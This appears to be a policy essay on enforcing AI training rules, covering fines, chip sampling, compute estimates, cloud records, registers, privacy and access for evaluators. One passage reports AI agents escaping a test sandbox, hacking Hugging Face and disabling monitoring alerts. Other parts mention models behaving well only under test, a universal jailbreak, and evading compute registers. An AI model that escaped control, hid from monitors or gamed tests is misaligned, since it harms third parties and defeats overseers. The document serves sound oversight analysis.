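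The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. If breaking the rule would gain it €60 million, a 10% chance of the full fine is enough to deter it. If the gain is €900 million, even certain detection would not deter it, because it would still be €300 million better off after paying the full fine.

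Higher fines can replace some inspection, because doubling the fine halves the detection probability the rule needs. If breaking the rule gains a company €60 million, a fine of €300 million requires a 20% chance of detection, while a fine of €1.2 billion requires only 5%. A legislator who dislikes intrusive inspection therefore has a reason to favour large penalties. Bentham similarly argued in the eighteenth century that the less certain a punishment is, the heavier it should be.

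Larger fines can make up for less inspection only up to a point. No fine deters a developer that is sure nobody will look, and a developer cannot pay more than it has. A new company with little revenue might face a maximum fine of only €15 million, even if it has a great deal of investors' money. Very large fines can also be self-defeating if officials hesitate to impose them for what may have been an honest counting mistake, because p then falls as F rises.

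The law can also require a developer that is caught to give up its profit from the breach as well as pay the fine. The condition then becomes p × (F + g) ≥ g, and a 60% chance of detection would deter a breach worth €900 million, which the fine alone could not deter. That chance is still high, and the authority would have to prove how much of the profit came from the breach.

The deterrence condition assumes that developers weigh the gain from a breach against the expected fine. Van der Heijden and Batura's *Enforcement concepts and styles* (2022) contrasts deterrence with enforcement based on helping firms comply, and with strategies that mix the two. If most developers want to obey, advice may prevent more breaches than fines would. But a developer that believes it is close to a decisive lead over its rivals may value that lead at more than any fine, and a fine does not undo the harm from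 a dangerous model. In those cases the authority has to find the breach early, and it needs a much higher detection probability than the deterrence condition suggests.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors do not always have to look at everything to reach a high detection probability. Suppose a developer owns N chips and uses d of them in a forbidden run. If inspectors check n chips at random, each of the d chips has a chance of about 1 − n/N of escaping the check. The chance that all of them escape is about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β, the chance of missing the breach that the authority is willing to accept, gives

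n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

With 100,000 chips and β at 5%, inspectors need about 60 random checks to catch a breach that uses 5,000 chips, and about 5,800 if it uses only 50. The share of chips used in the breach matters much more than the total number of chips. Inspectors would also need about 60 checks to catch a developer that used 500 of its 10,000 chips in a forbidden run.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses an approximate formula of this kind to decide how many items to examine. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* shows that in all cases relevant to the agency's inspections, the exact method gives either the same number or at most three fewer.

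Whether an authority needs 60 checks or 5,800 depends on the kind of training rule it enforces. If each chip sustains 10^15 FLOP/s, 5,000 chips need about 230 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, while 50 chips need more than 60 years. An authority enforcing a threshold of that size can therefore ignore the 50-chip case, but one enforcing a ban on a training method may not be able to, because a small experiment could break the ban. It would then have to check far more chips and learn more from each check, since the number of operations does not show which method the developer used.

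The formula rests on three assumptions:

- **The list of chips is complete.** A developer that keeps 5,000 chips off the list will pass every check of the others. Finding unlisted chips requires different methods.
- **The draw is random.** If the developer can choose or predict which chips the inspectors will examine, it can keep the forbidden work off those chips.
- **The check never errs.** If each check misses half of the offending chips it examines, the inspectors need about 120 checks instead of 60. If 1% of checks give a false alarm, 5,800 checks will also produce about 58 of them.

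*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) applies sampling to AI chips. In Shavit's design, each chip occasionally logs a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory, and inspectors examine the logs of randomly chosen chips. Inspectors can therefore detect forbidden work that a chip finished weeks before they arrived. His formula also allows for the chance that a chip took part in the run but made no log during it.

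Shavit calculated how many checks a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end, if a developer owned 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A run the size of GPT-3, a 2020 model trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, would require about 24,300 checks a year. A run of about 10^25 FLOP would require 771, and one slightly above 10^26 would require 60. Larger runs require fewer checks because they occupy more of the developer's chips, which makes them easier to catch.

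He also estimated how many chip checks it would take to find a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world. He assumed 10 million chips, more than five times the world's stock in 2022, each three times as fast as an H100. Under those assumptions, inspectors would need to make about 232,000 checks a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, 232 inspectors would be enough, somewhat fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate grows in proportion to the number of chips, so it depends heavily on how fast the industry expands.

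These figures are optimistic for several reasons. The detection probability applies only to runs at least twice as large as the target, since inspectors cannot use a log from early in a run to prove that the run later broke the limit. An authority can correct for this by halving its target, but that requires about twice as many checks. Several companies could also pool their chips so that each contributes only a small share. Shavit adds that many older chips lack the necessary security features. Some newer chips would need an exemption because they also do other work, such as climate modelling, and there is no straightforward way to tell which work is training.

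The sampling formula and the deterrence condition can lead to very different amounts of inspection. To deter the developer that would gain €60 million, the authority needs only a 10% chance of imposing the €600 million fine. If the forbidden run uses 5,000 of 100,000 chips and every detected breach leads to the full fine, three random checks are enough. An authority that wants a 95% chance of catching the run needs 60 checks. Three checks are appropriate if the main harm from a breach is unfair profit, and 60 if a single breach could be a disaster. Parker makes the same distinction when she writes that governments must almost always tolerate some non-compliance, but that it is more alarming in nuclear energy than in most other fields.

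### Whistleblowers, incident reports and lawsuits

An authority can also learn about breaches without routine inspections. Employees may report them, developers may have to disclose incidents, and people who are harmed may sue. These methods reveal little about developers that have done nothing wrong, so they are the natural alternatives to compare with an intrusive inspection programme.

Whistleblowers can raise the probability of detection. Suppose inspections give a 10% chance of a fine, and there is an independent 20% chance that an employee's report leads to one. The combined chance of a fine is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%, so a fine of €600 million deters gains of up to €168 million instead of €60 million. Protecting employees who come forward, as California's SB 53 does, may therefore do more than a large increase in inspection. But whistleblowers, like random sampling, are most likely to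 expose large runs, which many people know about, and least likely to expose a small experiment by a few loyal colleagues. They also have to realise that the run broke a rule, which is harder if the dispute is about what to count.

Incident reports give an authority information that only the developer has, but they depend on the developer noticing the incident and reporting it honestly. A training run above the legal limit may not cause an incident. Liability for harm gives developers a reason to guard against dangers that no regulator has thought of, but it deters poorly when the harm could exceed the value of everything the company owns.

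California's investigation of OpenAI shows how these methods work together. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from an isolated testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, and Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September. The following month, the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that he had demanded more information from the company and invited anyone who knew of similar incidents to come forward.

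Bonta sued on 16 November, about four months after the attack. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). His claims rest on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a much older and broader kind of claim. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

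California is seeking a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The complaint says OpenAI itself reported more than 80 cases in which its agents escaped its control in tests. If the court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, which would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's size. The court might count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The state has also asked the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices, and these demands are probably a more serious threat than the penalty.

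The suit still involves inspection through subpoenas, and a trial could force OpenAI to reveal far more than a routine check would. But the state began with a known attack and one suspect, so it is more likely to find something and does not need to inspect other developers. In Lerner's formula for a reasonable search, P, the probability of finding something, is high before the intrusion begins.

This approach is slow, and by the time the state acted, the agents had already broken into Hugging Face. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, before the Hugging Face attack. Companies admitted several incidents, including OpenAI's intrusion into an Australian government site, only after the attack, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Bonta says in the complaint that the true extent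 of the violations is still unknown because OpenAI has not been transparent. OpenAI may not know everything either. In October it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press.

Liability is also easy to apply in this case because the victim could detect the attack. A breach of a training rule may have no such victim. If the developer that reported 8 × 10^25 FLOP had really used 1.2 × 10^26 and its model had so far harmed nobody, there would be no incident to report and no damage to sue over. Unless an employee reported the breach, the authority would have to find it by checking the figure.

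## Checking the size of training runs, declared and undeclared

An authority that doubts a developer's declared compute for a training run can recalculate it from a few numbers that any large developer will have. There are two ways to combine these numbers, and Erben and colleagues recommend that the EU require developers to report both results.

### Two estimates of one run

One estimate starts from the model and its training data:

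compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces, often parts of words, that developers split the training text into. For each token, the chips multiply every weight by a number and add up the results, which takes about two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more, for a total of about six. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold.

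The other estimate starts from the hardware:

compute ≈ chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

The peak rate is the most FLOP a chip can perform per second, according to its manufacturer. Utilisation is the share of that rate the run achieved, typically between 20% and 60% for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Suppose the developer used 16,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP/s, at 40% utilisation for 35 days, which is about 3 million seconds. This gives 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, within 8% of the first estimate.

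Both formulas can give misleading results if the developer leaves out a detail. Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only part of their weights for each token, and the formula based on parameters should include only those weights. Halving the precision with which a chip stores numbers usually doubles its peak rate. The formula based on parameters also ignores some operations that increase with the length of the text, but these rarely change the total much. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compared this formula's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with a detailed calculation of 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

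Even two estimates that agree may leave out something the law counts. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a model whose Chinese developer reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. That figure excluded the cost of training its teacher, a stronger model called DeepSeek-R1. An inspector who checked only V3's final run could confirm every number and still miss the teacher's training.

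### What the inputs reveal

Each number in the formulas tells an outsider something about the developer's business.

| Input | What an outsider could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Parameters | How large the model is, and so roughly what it costs to run |
| Training tokens | How much data the developer has collected or generated |
| Number and type of chips | How much hardware the developer can devote to one model |
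| Utilisation | How efficiently its engineers use that hardware |
| Training time | When the run began and when a new model might be ready |

Developers may regard a model's design and dataset size as trade secrets. Utilisation can be confidential too, but Erben and colleagues consider it less sensitive, and outsiders can often learn about a company's chips from public announcements or its compute provider. The researchers therefore prefer the hardware estimate as the main basis for regulation. It also works for any training method.

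An authority can estimate the size of a training run from the average number of working chips, their average utilisation and the total running time. These figures reveal less than logs from every chip. The individual logs would also be very hard to use, because hardware in a cluster of 100,000 chips fails about every half hour.

The hardware estimate cannot show how compute on the same chips was divided between activities, which matters if the law exempts some of them. Casper and colleagues, for example, would let developers exclude from the total any work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the threshold does not discourage it. This exemption is sensible, but a developer that claims it has to explain what the chips were doing, and an authority needs details of the training process to check the claim. Exemptions therefore make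 the law more intrusive to enforce.

### What a comparison can prove

According to Erben and colleagues, honest estimates of the size of the same training run can differ by up to a factor of two. They treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. When the gap is between two and ten, the sensible response is to ask for the inputs and find out which one is wrong.

The authority can make a third estimate from electricity use. If each of the 16,000 chips in the example draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the run uses about 19 gigawatt-hours in 35 days. The developer would need to explain a bill for twice as much. The EU already requires developers of general-purpose models to document their known or estimated energy consumption, so this check needs little new information.

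None of this would resolve the case of the developer that reported 8 × 10^25 FLOP under a threshold of 10^26. If the true figure was 1.2 × 10^26, the developer understated it by a third, and good-faith estimates can easily differ by that much. Comparing estimates can reveal gross errors and clear a developer whose figure is far below the threshold, but it cannot decide a close case.

One solution is to ask for more paperwork near the threshold. Regulators could require any developer whose estimate exceeds 5 × 10^25 either to submit both calculations with their inputs or to accept that the law covers its model. This would burden a few developers that are below the threshold, but it would reveal much less about their work than reading their training logs would.

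Comparing the two estimates also fails if a developer falsifies the inputs to both formulas consistently, because the estimates will then agree. Erben and colleagues concede that their method cannot detect this fraud, since the authority sees only what the developer gives it. To check the figures directly, the authority or someone it trusts would need access to the hardware.

One proposal is to use the model's performance as a partial check that doesn't require access to company secrets. An authority could investigate a model that scores unusually well for its reported compute. But better training methods can also produce a strong model, so an authority that relied heavily on this check would repeatedly investigate the most inventive companies.

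### When developers should give notice

An authority has more time to prepare if it hears about a training run early, but the developer knows less at that stage. According to Erben and colleagues, a developer planning its infrastructure three to twelve months before training knows roughly how much compute it could use, but not how much it will use. The developer settles the model's design one to three months before training and tests it in small experiments during the last few weeks. It then commits the chips and fixes the configuration.

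The study recommends that developers give notice between a few days and two weeks before training begins, when they can estimate the compute confidently but haven't yet used most of it. Its summary gives a different date, placing the decision three to four weeks before training. In either case, the authority would have little time to do more than check the calculation and prepare its questions. It could not test the model, which would not exist yet, so the study proposes further reports when training ends and when the model is final.

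A notice filed before a training run would include the planned number of chips, their expected utilisation, and the shortest and longest likely training times. The authority could later compare this plan with the actual run. A developer that planned a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP and then declared 8 × 10^25 would have to explain the change, and that explanation would be easier to check than a figure reported only after the run.

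This timing depends on training having a beginning. Some developers may move to continuous training, in which they keep updating a model and its compute accumulates, with no single moment when they commit to a run. Erben and colleagues would require these developers to give notice when they commit to a programme that they expect to cross the threshold within a set period.

### What compute providers can confirm

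A developer that rents its chips leaves records with the compute provider. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what providers could tell a regulator without reading their customers' code or data. It draws on providers' privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers.

Billing records show which chips a customer rented and for how long. Customers can hardly falsify these records, because the provider creates them. Providers also measure electricity use and the traffic between machines to find faults, and some record how busy each chip is. They do not normally inspect the code or the training data, and their terms of service generally forbid it without the customer's permission or a legal order.

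A provider can use billing records alone to calculate the most compute a customer could have used. Suppose the developer that reported 8 × 10^25 FLOP had rented 40,000 chips for 100 days, each with a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP/s. At full speed, the chips would have performed about 3.5 × 10^26 operations. At a realistic utilisation of 20% to 60%, the total would be between 7 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^26, a range that includes the threshold. The declared figure would mean that the chips ran at only 23% of their peak rate, or that they spent part of the time on other work. The records would not prove a breach, but the authority could ask the developer why utilisation was so low or what other work the chips did.

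The provider's measurements of utilisation can replace the guess of 20% to 60%. Patterns of electricity use and network traffic can help distinguish one large training run from several small ones, or from a finished model answering users. Heim and colleagues cite software that used such data to recognise different kinds of AI work with 95% accuracy. They warn that researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves under controlled conditions, and that a 5% error rate may be too high in practice. At that rate, a provider running 2,000 large but innocent jobs would wrongly suspect about 100 of them.

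For this reason, they suggest combining the measurements with a declaration. The customer says what it intends to run, the provider checks whether its measurements fit the declaration, and a person looks into the doubtful cases. The provider could report to the government only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, so the government would learn nothing about customers whose declarations were plausible.

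Checking a developer's reports against its compute provider's records works best when the two are independent, and often they are not. When Heim and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had close financial ties with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon. A provider that profits from its customer's success has a reason to support a false report, and if the two are the same company, as at Google, the provider's records are also self-reports. Heim and colleagues propose closer outside scrutiny in these cases, protection for whistleblowers and possibly licences for large compute providers, which they could lose for failing to report honestly.

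When a training run is spread across several providers, each provider sees only its own share. Providers could work out the total by using common reporting formats and exchanging information about their largest customers, but competitors would then learn more about each other's business. It might be better for each provider to report separately to the authority, which could add up the shares.

Many of the relevant data centres are also abroad. Erben and colleagues estimate that about 75% of the world's data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments, above all the United States, or would have to enforce its law beyond its borders. Governments have already clashed over access to data held in other countries. The European Court of Justice has twice struck down arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States because they did not adequately protect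 Europeans' privacy. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes one solution, in which a provider would report to the government of the customer's country, which would share some of the information with its partners.

Erben and colleagues also suggest a voluntary version, in which a developer asks its cloud provider for the records and submits them as proof. This avoids most of the legal difficulties, including any constitutional limits on what American officials may demand from a cloud company. An honest developer accused of cheating would have good reason to agree, while a dishonest one would refuse. Refusal wouldn't prove cheating, but it would give the authority a reason to investigate that developer next.

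### Looking for undeclared runs

All these checks start with a declared run or a developer under suspicion. Random sampling of listed chips could miss an undeclared run, so to find one the authority has to discover who has enough chips for it.

*Customer identification* would require compute providers to establish who is renting large amounts of compute. Banks have similar duties, often called "know your customer", to prevent money laundering. Providers already collect names, addresses, payment details and login IP addresses, but a determined customer can falsify much of this. Heim and colleagues suggest investigating the largest customers as thoroughly as banks investigate risky clients, which can include commissioning reports on who ultimately owns a company.

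The number of customers an identification scheme covers depends on how large an account must be before the scheme applies. In early 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of every foreign customer, whatever the size of the account. The rule was intended partly to find people training advanced AI, but it would also have applied to a foreign shopkeeper renting a small server for a website. Critics objected to the loss of privacy and doubted that the rule would stop many attackers. Heim and colleagues would require identification for AI purposes only from customers with access to enough compute to train the most advanced models, and any one provider has few such customers.

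*Cluster registers* list where large groups of connected chips are and who owns them. The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 applied to clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 FLOP/s, equivalent to 100,000 chips of 10^15 FLOP/s each. This threshold was too high to cover every owner able to carry out a 10^26 FLOP training run, which takes about 32,000 such chips 90 days at 40% utilisation. A lower threshold would close this gap but would also require reports from more owners who use their chips for scientific computing or for running finished models.

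*Chip sales records* would help the authority check the register. If manufacturers had to report large sales, and owners had to report resales, the authority could spot a company that had bought 50,000 chips but registered only 20,000. It would also learn what every other large buyer was planning to build. Records that began today would miss chips already sold, which remain useful for years.

*Satellite images and energy data* do not depend on anyone's honesty. A data centre big enough for the largest runs has a conspicuous building, cooling equipment and a very large electricity supply. But other industries also use a lot of power, and neither source shows what a data centre's chips are computing, which may not be AI training at all. Erben and colleagues think that monitoring through satellites, energy use and other intelligence may be best kept as a last resort against high-risk companies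 suspected of persistent fraud. They also mention monitoring on the chips themselves, but judged in 2025 that the technology was not yet available.

These checks all collect information about people who have broken no rule, because an authority looking for an undeclared run has to examine people who had nothing to declare. If 200 companies own clusters large enough for the register and one of them is hiding a run, the register holds information about 199 innocent owners. Recording that a company owns a cluster in a particular place is a small intrusion, and much of that information may already be public, but a list of everything its customers did there would be a large one. The authority can limit the intrusion by collecting only ownership and size from everyone, and asking for usage records only when it finds a discrepancy.

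### When training needs fewer chips

The number of people an authority has to watch depends on how many chips it takes to train a dangerous model, and reaching any given level of capability takes fewer chips over time. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses an estimate that training an equally good model takes about a third as much compute each year as it did the year before. At that rate, a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP today would require about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 1.2 × 10^24 in four. The number of chips needed for a 90-day run would fall from 32,000 to about 3,600 and then to about 400, even if chips got no faster.

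This estimate is uncertain, because testing it with the largest models would be extremely expensive and improvements can come suddenly, but the direction is hardly in doubt. A threshold that stays at 10^26 will miss the same capability within a year or two. If legislators lower the threshold to keep up, they will have to watch many more people. A register that starts at 30,000 chips contains a few very rich companies, while one that starts at 400 would probably include many universities and ordinary businesses.

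The policy writer Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that as compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more companies, including small ones, so legislators will want to raise it. But raising it will exempt smaller models with the abilities that once worried them. He noted that 18 months after GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4, which had 1.8 trillion, on important tests.

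How serious this is depends on the purpose of the rule. Erben and colleagues would raise the EU threshold to 10^26 because they want the authority to study only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The compute used for notable models grew four- to five-fold each year between 2018 and 2024, and developers have tended to use their efficiency gains to train even larger models. An authority that wants only early warning of new capabilities can therefore raise its threshold regularly and keep watching about the same number of companies, but it accepts that older capabilities will spread.

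A size cap meant to keep a capability out of everyone's hands has to be lowered as the capability takes less compute to achieve, and inspections then have to cover smaller training runs. For example, one proposal that Rahman discusses would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and register every cluster equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110 was more than 6,000 times higher.

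Distributed training makes the same choice harder. Developers have traditionally trained large models in one place, because the chips have to exchange data constantly over very fast connections. Newer methods need much less communication, so the chips can be spread across many sites. A developer may want this because one site can't supply enough electricity, and universities could use it to pool their equipment. But smaller sites are harder to see from a satellite, and each may be below the size at which owners must register.

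Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, used a computer model to estimate whether a developer could exceed the existing thresholds while staying off every proposed register, and concluded that a determined one could. The hardware would cost tens of millions of dollars at the EU threshold and several billion at California's, so few would attempt the second. The result is an extrapolation, since the largest published run of the kind he studied used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the EU threshold. He acknowledges substantial uncertainty about precise values above 10^26 FLOP.

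He also rated possible countermeasures by their effectiveness and by the burden they would place on people who have nothing to do with illegal training. The ratings are his own judgements, and these are some of them:

| Countermeasure | Against private developers | Against governments | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
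| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |

The table is fairly encouraging for privacy, because the most intrusive measures are not the most useful. Monitoring everybody's internet traffic would achieve almost nothing, while protecting and rewarding whistleblowers would help a great deal. A run spread over many sites needs more people to install and maintain the equipment, and any of them could report it. Rahman adds that such large purchases leave financial records, which investigators already know how to follow. The chip register's low burden is more debatable. He argues that ordinary research workstations would be exempt even under the strictest proposal, but a laboratory with a few dozen advanced chips would have to tell the government where they were.

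### Does control of compute lead to general surveillance?

Some critics think that governments will extend monitoring beyond a few companies. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably be ineffective or counterproductive, and would concentrate power in a few hands. The falling cost of training strengthens this warning, because each year more people will be able to afford a capability that a government has promised to control. Each extension of the register will look like a small step, but after enough of them the government would be monitoring ordinary computers.

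Ball made a related objection, comparing attempts to control AI development with the war on drugs. He feared that they would push much of it out of sight and leave governments with less control than before. If he is right, people would lose privacy without even gaining security. However, he didn't expect the leading companies to hide their runs, and he thought training was unlikely ever to spread across millions of personal devices.

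The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for accepting very intrusive surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He asked what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make from common materials. Among billions of people, a few would want to destroy a city, and punishing them afterwards would not bring it back. The only protection might be to watch everyone closely enough to stop them in time. Bostrom imagined people wearing devices that recorded what they did, and recognised that a tyrant could abuse such a system. He argued that if some future technology is this dangerous and easy to use, a society without extremely effective prevention will probably be devastated.

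Bostrom supposes a benefit so large that, under the weighing test for searches, it would justify almost any intrusion. If that supposition is true, the argument is hard to fault, but it concerns dangers that one person or a small group could create cheaply. The most advanced models cannot be trained that way today, because a run of 10^26 FLOP needs tens of thousands of expensive chips for months. Even someone who accepts Bostrom's argument about easily made weapons therefore has no reason yet to monitor personal laptops.

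The usual reply to Howard is also that only very large users need watching. Heim and colleagues point out that few customers of any provider could train a frontier model. A government can keep records on several dozen companies without learning about its citizens' private lives, much as it supervises banks without tracking every shopper.

The reply is convincing for the thresholds now in law, but only if governments are willing to stop regulating capabilities once they become cheap. A legislature could commit itself to this by writing a lower limit into the statute, for example by forbidding the authority to demand records from owners of fewer than 1,000 chips. Officials could not then extend the system by themselves, because lowering the limit would require a public debate and a vote. But the authority would knowingly miss some runs below the limit, just as Congress knowingly missed some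 home distillers.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how dangerous a capability remains after it becomes cheap. Erben and colleagues suggest that a risky new model may later become harmless as society adapts and defenders get AI models of their own. Software companies could, for instance, use a powerful model to fix weaknesses in their products before criminals could afford to train a similar one. If most dangers fade in this way, an authority can watch only the largest developers and let its threshold rise. The danger of AI helping someone make a biological weapon might not fade, since vaccines and hospitals improve much more slowly than software. People who expect such lasting dangers will want the threshold to fall, and they should say how small a cluster they are prepared to inspect.

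## Checking how a model was trained and tested

An inspector can estimate the size of a training run from chip counts and electricity bills, but not which data the developer used or which behaviour it rewarded. That requires the training data, the code, the logs and some checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Even these may not be enough, since sometimes only the engineers who ran a safety test know which results they left out of the report.

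TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety group. A model that does well on a test of whether it lets people shut it down may have learned to accept shutdown in general, or its developer may have trained it to do well on that test. An outsider who can only put questions to the finished model cannot tell which. Steidley thinks only the training data and the evaluation logs can show which explanation is right.

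### Matching the access to the claim

The access an inspector needs depends on the claim the inspector is checking. The table below lists some claims that a training or testing rule could require a developer to make.

| Developer's claim | Evidence that would test it | Why a lighter check may fail |
|---|---|---|
| We ran the safety tests we describe | Dated logs and full transcripts of the tests | A summary can leave out the tests that went badly |
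| The model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon | A version without training to refuse, permission to train it further, and several weeks | The public version may refuse to give answers that it could give |
| The safeguards on the released model work | The exact version released, with its filters | The developer may have changed the safeguards after the test |
| Training did not reward deception | Training code, records of what earned a reward, and checkpoints | The finished model may behave well only when it detects a test |
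| Our monitoring catches AI agents that misbehave | The monitoring code, and permission to try to evade it | Past alerts show only what the monitor caught |
| We did not use a forbidden training method | Code and records from every research project, and interviews | The developer may have used the method in a project the inspector did not see |

Inspectors need the widest access when they check a ban on a training method, because the developer has to show that it did not use the method. If a law forbade recursive self-improvement, an inspector could prove a breach from one log but would have to look across all the developer's research to confirm compliance. Developers already use AI models to help write code, so the inspector would also have to judge when help with programming becomes the design of a new model. If the engineers were free to talk, they could explain what they did much faster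 than an outsider could work it out from the code.

### What limited access has cost evaluators

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models shortly before release, on terms the developer set. METR, a California nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's o3 in this way in April 2025. It reported that it had tested the model in a relatively short time, with only simple software for running it as an agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself). METR expected that more effort would have improved the model's performance. Its results were therefore closer to a minimum for what o3 could do than to the maximum, which is usually what matters for a safety rule.

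A year later, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, faced a different limit when it could not properly test the final version of a model whose safeguards it had broken. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets a model to answer many kinds of harmful request. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that its own tests confirmed that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak it had verified. Without a proper test by the institute, the public had to take OpenAI's word that the safeguards now worked.

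Developers restrict what evaluators can do with a model, what they learn about it, and how long they have to test it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the options for each and what an evaluator gains from them.

With *black-box access*, evaluators can ask the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. This is enough to find common faults, but finding rare ones is slow. If a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 tasks, evaluators need to give it about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

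*Grey-box access* adds a limited view of the model's internal workings. Evaluators may, for example, see the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. They can multiply these probabilities to calculate the chance of a particular dangerous answer directly, even if it is one in a million. They may also be able to train the model further on their own data, which can bring out abilities that its safety training hid.

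The same probabilities can reveal part of the model's design. A model calculates the probabilities for perhaps 100,000 possible tokens from a much shorter list of internal numbers. Someone who collects enough sets of probabilities can work out how long that list is, and so learn something about the model's size and structure.

*White-box access* lets evaluators examine and change everything inside the model. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which this access exposed dangerous behaviour that questions alone had missed. It also carries the greatest security risk, because an evaluator who sees enough of the model's internals may be able to reconstruct some of its weights.

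Information about the model can matter as much as access to it. A developer that reports only tests run with safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak. Full transcripts would show this, but they may also contain hazardous details, such as facts about specific pathogens. A developer may instead offer only an assurance, as when OpenAI formally stated to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. That assurance is useful only if OpenAI was honest and its internal tests were good.

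Charnock and colleagues combine these options into three access levels. AL1 provides black-box access and minimal information, and might suit a minor update. AL2 adds grey-box access and substantial information, and might suit a model with a significant jump in capability. AL3 provides white-box access and comprehensive information, and might suit a model whose release depends on the results. They propose these levels because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

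The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Evaluators with one to three weeks can run existing tests but usually cannot design new ones or repeat those that failed.

The three levels are a good guide for testing dangerous capabilities. They fit a rule on training methods less well, because an inspector may learn less about how a model was trained from white-box access to the finished model than from an hour's interview with an engineer who worked on it.

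### Anthropic's pledge and its arrangement with Accenture

In autumn 2026, the two leading American developers promised outsiders much deeper access. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised the same. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer for a period with access to some internal systems.

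Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced the first arrangement on 18 September. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, will lead the work. Its staff will test Anthropic's models and safeguards, and assess the models' alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developer intends.

Anthropic describes the access as "comparable to an employee's". Assessors are to watch models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to staff. They could then check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. In principle, this access would let them check nearly every claim in the table above. But Anthropic says that many details are still undecided, and that no standards exist for what assessors should see or how they should report. Outsiders therefore cannot yet judge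 whether Anthropic is keeping its pledge.

An ordinary employee does not see everything either. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR suggested a more precise standard in October. Under this standard, an assessor would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code and simulation tools, as an employee who studies similar questions. The standard is useful because a regulator can check it by asking what the developer's own safety researchers can open and comparing that with what the assessor can open.

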